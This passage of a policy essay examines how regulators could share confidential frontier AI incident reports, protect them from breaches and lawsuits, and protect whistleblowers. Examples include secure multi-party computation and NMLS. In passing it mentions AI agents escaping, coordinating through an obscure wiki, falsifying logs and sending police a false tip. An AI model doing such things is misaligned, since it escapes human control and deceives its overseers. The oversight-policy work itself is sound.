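| First yearly summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* seems broad enough to let New York share reports with California or even a foreign government. California law does not clearly let California share reports with New York, because "state agencies" probably means California's own. If California received a report that New York needed, it might have to send it through the federal government. Neither state has to share any information with the other.

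New York also exempts the reports it shares from disclosure, but only under its own public-records law, which does not bind agencies elsewhere. If New York sent a report to a state with no such exemption, a resident there might be able to obtain it. New York officials who worried about this could decide not to share the report.

The yearly summaries will not fill the gap. They must be anonymized and aggregated, which is difficult when so few companies are covered. If a summary mentioned one loss of control in a year when newspapers had reported one, readers would know which company was involved. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first summary as due on January 1, 2027. It may be very short, since none of the agent escapes of 2026 clearly met the state's definition of a reportable incident.

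### A channel built for financial regulators

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for sharing confidential AI reports. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that developers use only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have.

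The obvious candidate is NMLS, the system through which states license mortgage lenders and money transmitters. NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing* explains that each money services business's data are confidential but visible to every state regulator, and that the public gets only totals that do not reveal any one company's figures. Under the federal law behind the system, documents submitted to NMLS keep their existing confidentiality and legal privileges. A report that New York emailed to another state would not have this protection.

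Whether AI reports would qualify is less clear. The law's protection for "any information or material" provided to the system seems broad enough to cover them, but the law allows sharing only with officials who oversee the mortgage or financial services industry. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which oversees neither. California's financial regulator could join the exchange, but it does not administer the state's AI law. A court might also doubt that Congress meant a mortgage licensing law to protect a report about an escaped AI agent.

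The platform could still be a useful stopgap, and a short federal amendment adding state AI offices to the permitted recipients would remove most of the doubt. New York law offers a precedent for combining secrecy with sharing. It exempts local governments' cyberattack reports from public-records requests but lets officials share them with state and federal agencies, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website.

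### Sharing within the EU and across borders

EU authorities have a clearer legal basis for sharing reports. Under the AI Act, a national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must notify the European Commission immediately. An authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Article 78 requires all these bodies to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

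The reporting duty for high-risk systems does not start until December 2027. Financial supervisors hold their registers of technology suppliers under a separate law with its own secrecy rules, so an AI Office official who wanted to know which banks used a faulty model could not just search those registers.

Article 78 permits the exchange of confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have signed a confidentiality arrangement that offers adequate protection. Without such an arrangement, the Commission could not send California the documents it obtained from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI is based there.

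A single legal clause can block this kind of exchange, as one did in finance. The 2010 US law that required reports on swaps let foreign regulators see the data only if they first agreed to cover the legal costs of any lawsuit over their use of it. Many governments could not legally make such an open-ended promise. Congress removed the condition in December 2015.

Authorities also worry about what a recipient will do with a report. A foreign government might use an account of a developer's weaknesses to fine the company, help a domestic competitor or plan an intrusion. Authorities could more easily agree to share a few fields than whole reports. To protect its own hospitals, a foreign regulator needs to know that version 3.2 of M-0417, the model in the invented comma case, misreads numbers and that the developer has withdrawn it, but it doesn't need the developer's internal emails.

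### When the regulator is breached

In January 2024, intruders got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used it to submit their security plans, assessments of their weak points, and personal details of people to be checked for terrorist ties. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruders had copied any, but it could not rule out unauthorized access and had to warn the companies.

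The intruders came in through remote-access equipment made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same products. Congress had let the chemical security program's legal authority expire in July 2023, and CISA was still keeping the program's sensitive files about six months later.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, announced a worse breach in April 2025. Attackers had read emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances, according to Bloomberg for well over a year. Bloomberg also reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had reduced the information they shared with the agency electronically. A breach can therefore lead firms to share less with a regulator afterward.

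Attackers also target independent evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both events as near misses.

### Collecting less and keeping it apart

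An authority can limit what a breach exposes by collecting less data. McKernon and colleagues propose that a model registry require only the information it needs for its purposes, such as a high-level description of a model's architecture. The chemical case is also a reason to set a deletion date for every sensitive file. But collecting less can make it harder to notify people of a breach. In the chemical case, CISA had not asked for contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to rely on the plants to tell them.

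Separate databases limit the damage from a single breach. Suppose five authorities each hold a fifth of the reports, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is about 10%, compared with 2% for a single shared database. The expected loss is the same because each breach exposes only a fifth of the reports, but losing everything at once is extremely unlikely. That advantage disappears if all five use the same vulnerable equipment, and one well-funded database may be more secure than five poorly funded ones.

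Authorities can still match reports in separate databases if they share a small index:

| Information | Where it stays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' names and registered model codes | Public registry | Anyone |
| Date and type of each incident, with model and system codes | Shared index | Trained staff at every participating authority |
| Full incident report | The authority that received it | Its own investigators, and others who show a need |
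| Raw logs, weights and test records | The developer | Inspectors on site |

In the comma example, the index alone would show that M-0417 appeared in reports from a hospital, a lender and a water utility. The three regulators could then decide whether to share their full files with one another. The index would be valuable to an attacker, but much less so than the reports.

On-site inspection keeps the most sensitive material out of government databases, but a company could alter the records after the inspectors leave. To detect this, the inspectors can take away a hash of each file and later check that the file still matches.

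### What METR was not allowed to publish

Anthropic has begun a voluntary form of on-site inspection. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

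In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

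Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check most of the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it, so another expert might have read it differently. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

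Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed another part of the same report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and did neither. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that METR received later. Evaluators who see more may be able to publish a smaller share of it, though two cases are too few to prove a pattern.

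Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others cannot examine. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was writing in a personal capacity, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Two bank examiners who check a capital ratio against an agreed formula would get much the same answer. An AI evaluator often has to interpret the evidence, and if the evidence is hidden, others cannot check that interpretation, which is the part of the work most likely to be wrong.

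Anthropic's stated reason justifies keeping training secrets from competitors, but it is a weak reason to keep them from a regulator that does not build models. A law could require developers to give the authority the full text and to justify each redaction in the public version. It could also make redactions expire after, say, 18 months unless the developer showed that the information was still dangerous or valuable. Much of it probably would be neither by then, because methods in this industry change quickly.

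### Adding numbers without revealing them

Sometimes an authority needs only a total. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose firms A, B and C had 12, 7 and 21 control incidents last quarter. Each firm splits its number into three shares that add up to that number modulo 100, meaning only the last two digits of the sum count.

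Firm A chooses two shares at random, 35 and 81. Its third share must be 96, because 35 + 81 + 96 = 212, and the last two digits are 12. The others do the same:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 35 | 81 | 96 | 12 |
| B's number | 58 | 20 | 29 | 7 |
| C's number | 44 | 63 | 14 | 21 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 37 | 64 | 39 | 40 |

Each firm keeps one of its own shares and sends one to each of the other two firms. It then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers are 37, 64 and 39, which add up to 140, or 40 modulo 100, so the total is 40. The only share of B's number that A has seen is 58, which B could have sent whatever its number was. In practice the firms would use a modulus far above any possible total, because modulo 100 they could not distinguish 40 incidents from 140.

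Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed using such methods for financial exposures in 2012. Banks could reveal their combined lending against real estate, for example, without showing their books to competitors. Archegos's banks could have used the same method to learn the firm's total exposure, but they would have needed a common code for Archegos and a reason to run the calculation.

With this method, firms can still share their numbers with each other and use the total to work out another firm's, and no cryptography can prevent that. If B and C tell each other their numbers, they can subtract 7 and 21 from the total of 40 and learn that A had 12. If two firms out of 1,000 did this, they would learn only the sum for the other 998. There are so few frontier AI developers that a total for them could easily expose one company's number.

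Repeated totals can also reveal what a single firm reported. If C leaves the group next quarter and the total falls from 40 to 19, everyone can guess roughly what C had been reporting. To hide this, the firms could add a random number between −10 and 10 to each total. But a true total of 40 could then appear as anything from 30 to 50, and the authority might not notice that incidents had risen by a quarter.

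The method also does not check whether the inputs are true. If A entered 2 instead of 12, the total would be 30 and nobody would notice the error. Inspectors would still have to compare a sample of the inputs with the companies' records. An authority cannot tell from a total which model failed, so the method suits statistics better than investigations.

Using a related technique, two regulators could compare their lists of model codes so that each learns only which codes appear on both. A health regulator and a financial supervisor would learn that they both had M-0417, but nothing about each other's remaining cases. Exchanging plain hashes of the codes would not be safe, because anyone with the registry could hash every code in it and look for matches. For regulators in the same country, a law that lets them share the codes would be much simpler.

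### What aviation learned about candor

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood the instructions for their approach. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting program the following year. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

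NIST, a standards agency that does not regulate developers, might be the closest American equivalent to NASA for AI. Federal guidance now invites companies to report incidents and near misses to NIST and two other agencies. But anonymity in aviation depends on there being hundreds of thousands of pilots. If NIST published a note about an unnamed developer whose agents had used an obscure wiki as a message board, most people in the industry would know which company it meant. The NASA program also protects individuals from their regulator, whereas an AI company is more likely to worry about lawsuits.

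### Protecting the report but not the facts

A candid incident report can record when a developer discovered a problem and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Public-records exemptions don't solve this problem, because a court can order the developer to hand over its own copy of the report. New York's AI law does not create a new right to sue, but Bot Mutiny notes that it does not address lawsuits under other laws.

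New York gives hospitals better protection. The public health law on the New York State Senate's website shields their incident reports from both public-records requests and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Such protection has limits. A fired worker sought two internal hospital reports, and in a 2026 decision published by the New York State Courts, an appeals court ruled under a related law that the trial judge had been wrong to treat both as exempt.

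The main objection to a safe harbor, the legal term for this kind of conditional protection, is that it could shield negligence. Suppose engineers warned their managers three times about a security flaw in a test environment, and the managers did nothing. If the company could make those warnings secret by putting them in an incident report, the victim of the next break-in might be unable to prove what the managers knew.

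The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 offers a good compromise. A plaintiff cannot obtain the report a company files under the Act or use it as evidence, but this protection covers only documents that the company created solely for the report. A plaintiff would have to do more work to build a case, but could still obtain the engineers' original emails and the system's logs.

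An AI law could copy this rule and withhold the protection from reports that are late or knowingly false. It should not copy another part of the 2022 act, which restricts regulators from using information obtained solely from a report to take action against the company. An authority that learns from a report that a model is dangerous must be able to act on it. GovAI recommends testing legal protections before relying on them, which seems wise, because aviation's experience with pilots is weak evidence of how a company's lawyers would respond.

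### Employees who report what the company does not

If a company prefers to stay silent despite a safe harbor, authorities depend on its employees to report. California has done more to protect these employees than New York. Its SB 53 includes whistleblower protections that New York's RAISE Act lacks, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), though New York's general labor law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety.

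Under SB 53, whose text the law firm Sidley reproduces, a developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Officials may pass employees' reports to other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records disclosure. They should first remove names and identifying details, because an account of a meeting that five people attended could reveal who reported it.

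The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside contractor would not qualify, and an engineer who builds agents and notices them falsifying logs might not either. The EU's rules cover more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since late 2025.

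Both sets of rules have the same weakness as the reporting duties they support. An employee who reveals that an agent sent the police a false tip may have no protection under either law, because the incident may be neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the AI Act. If legislators required companies to report control incidents, concealing one would be a violation, and the existing protections would be more likely to cover an employee who revealed it.
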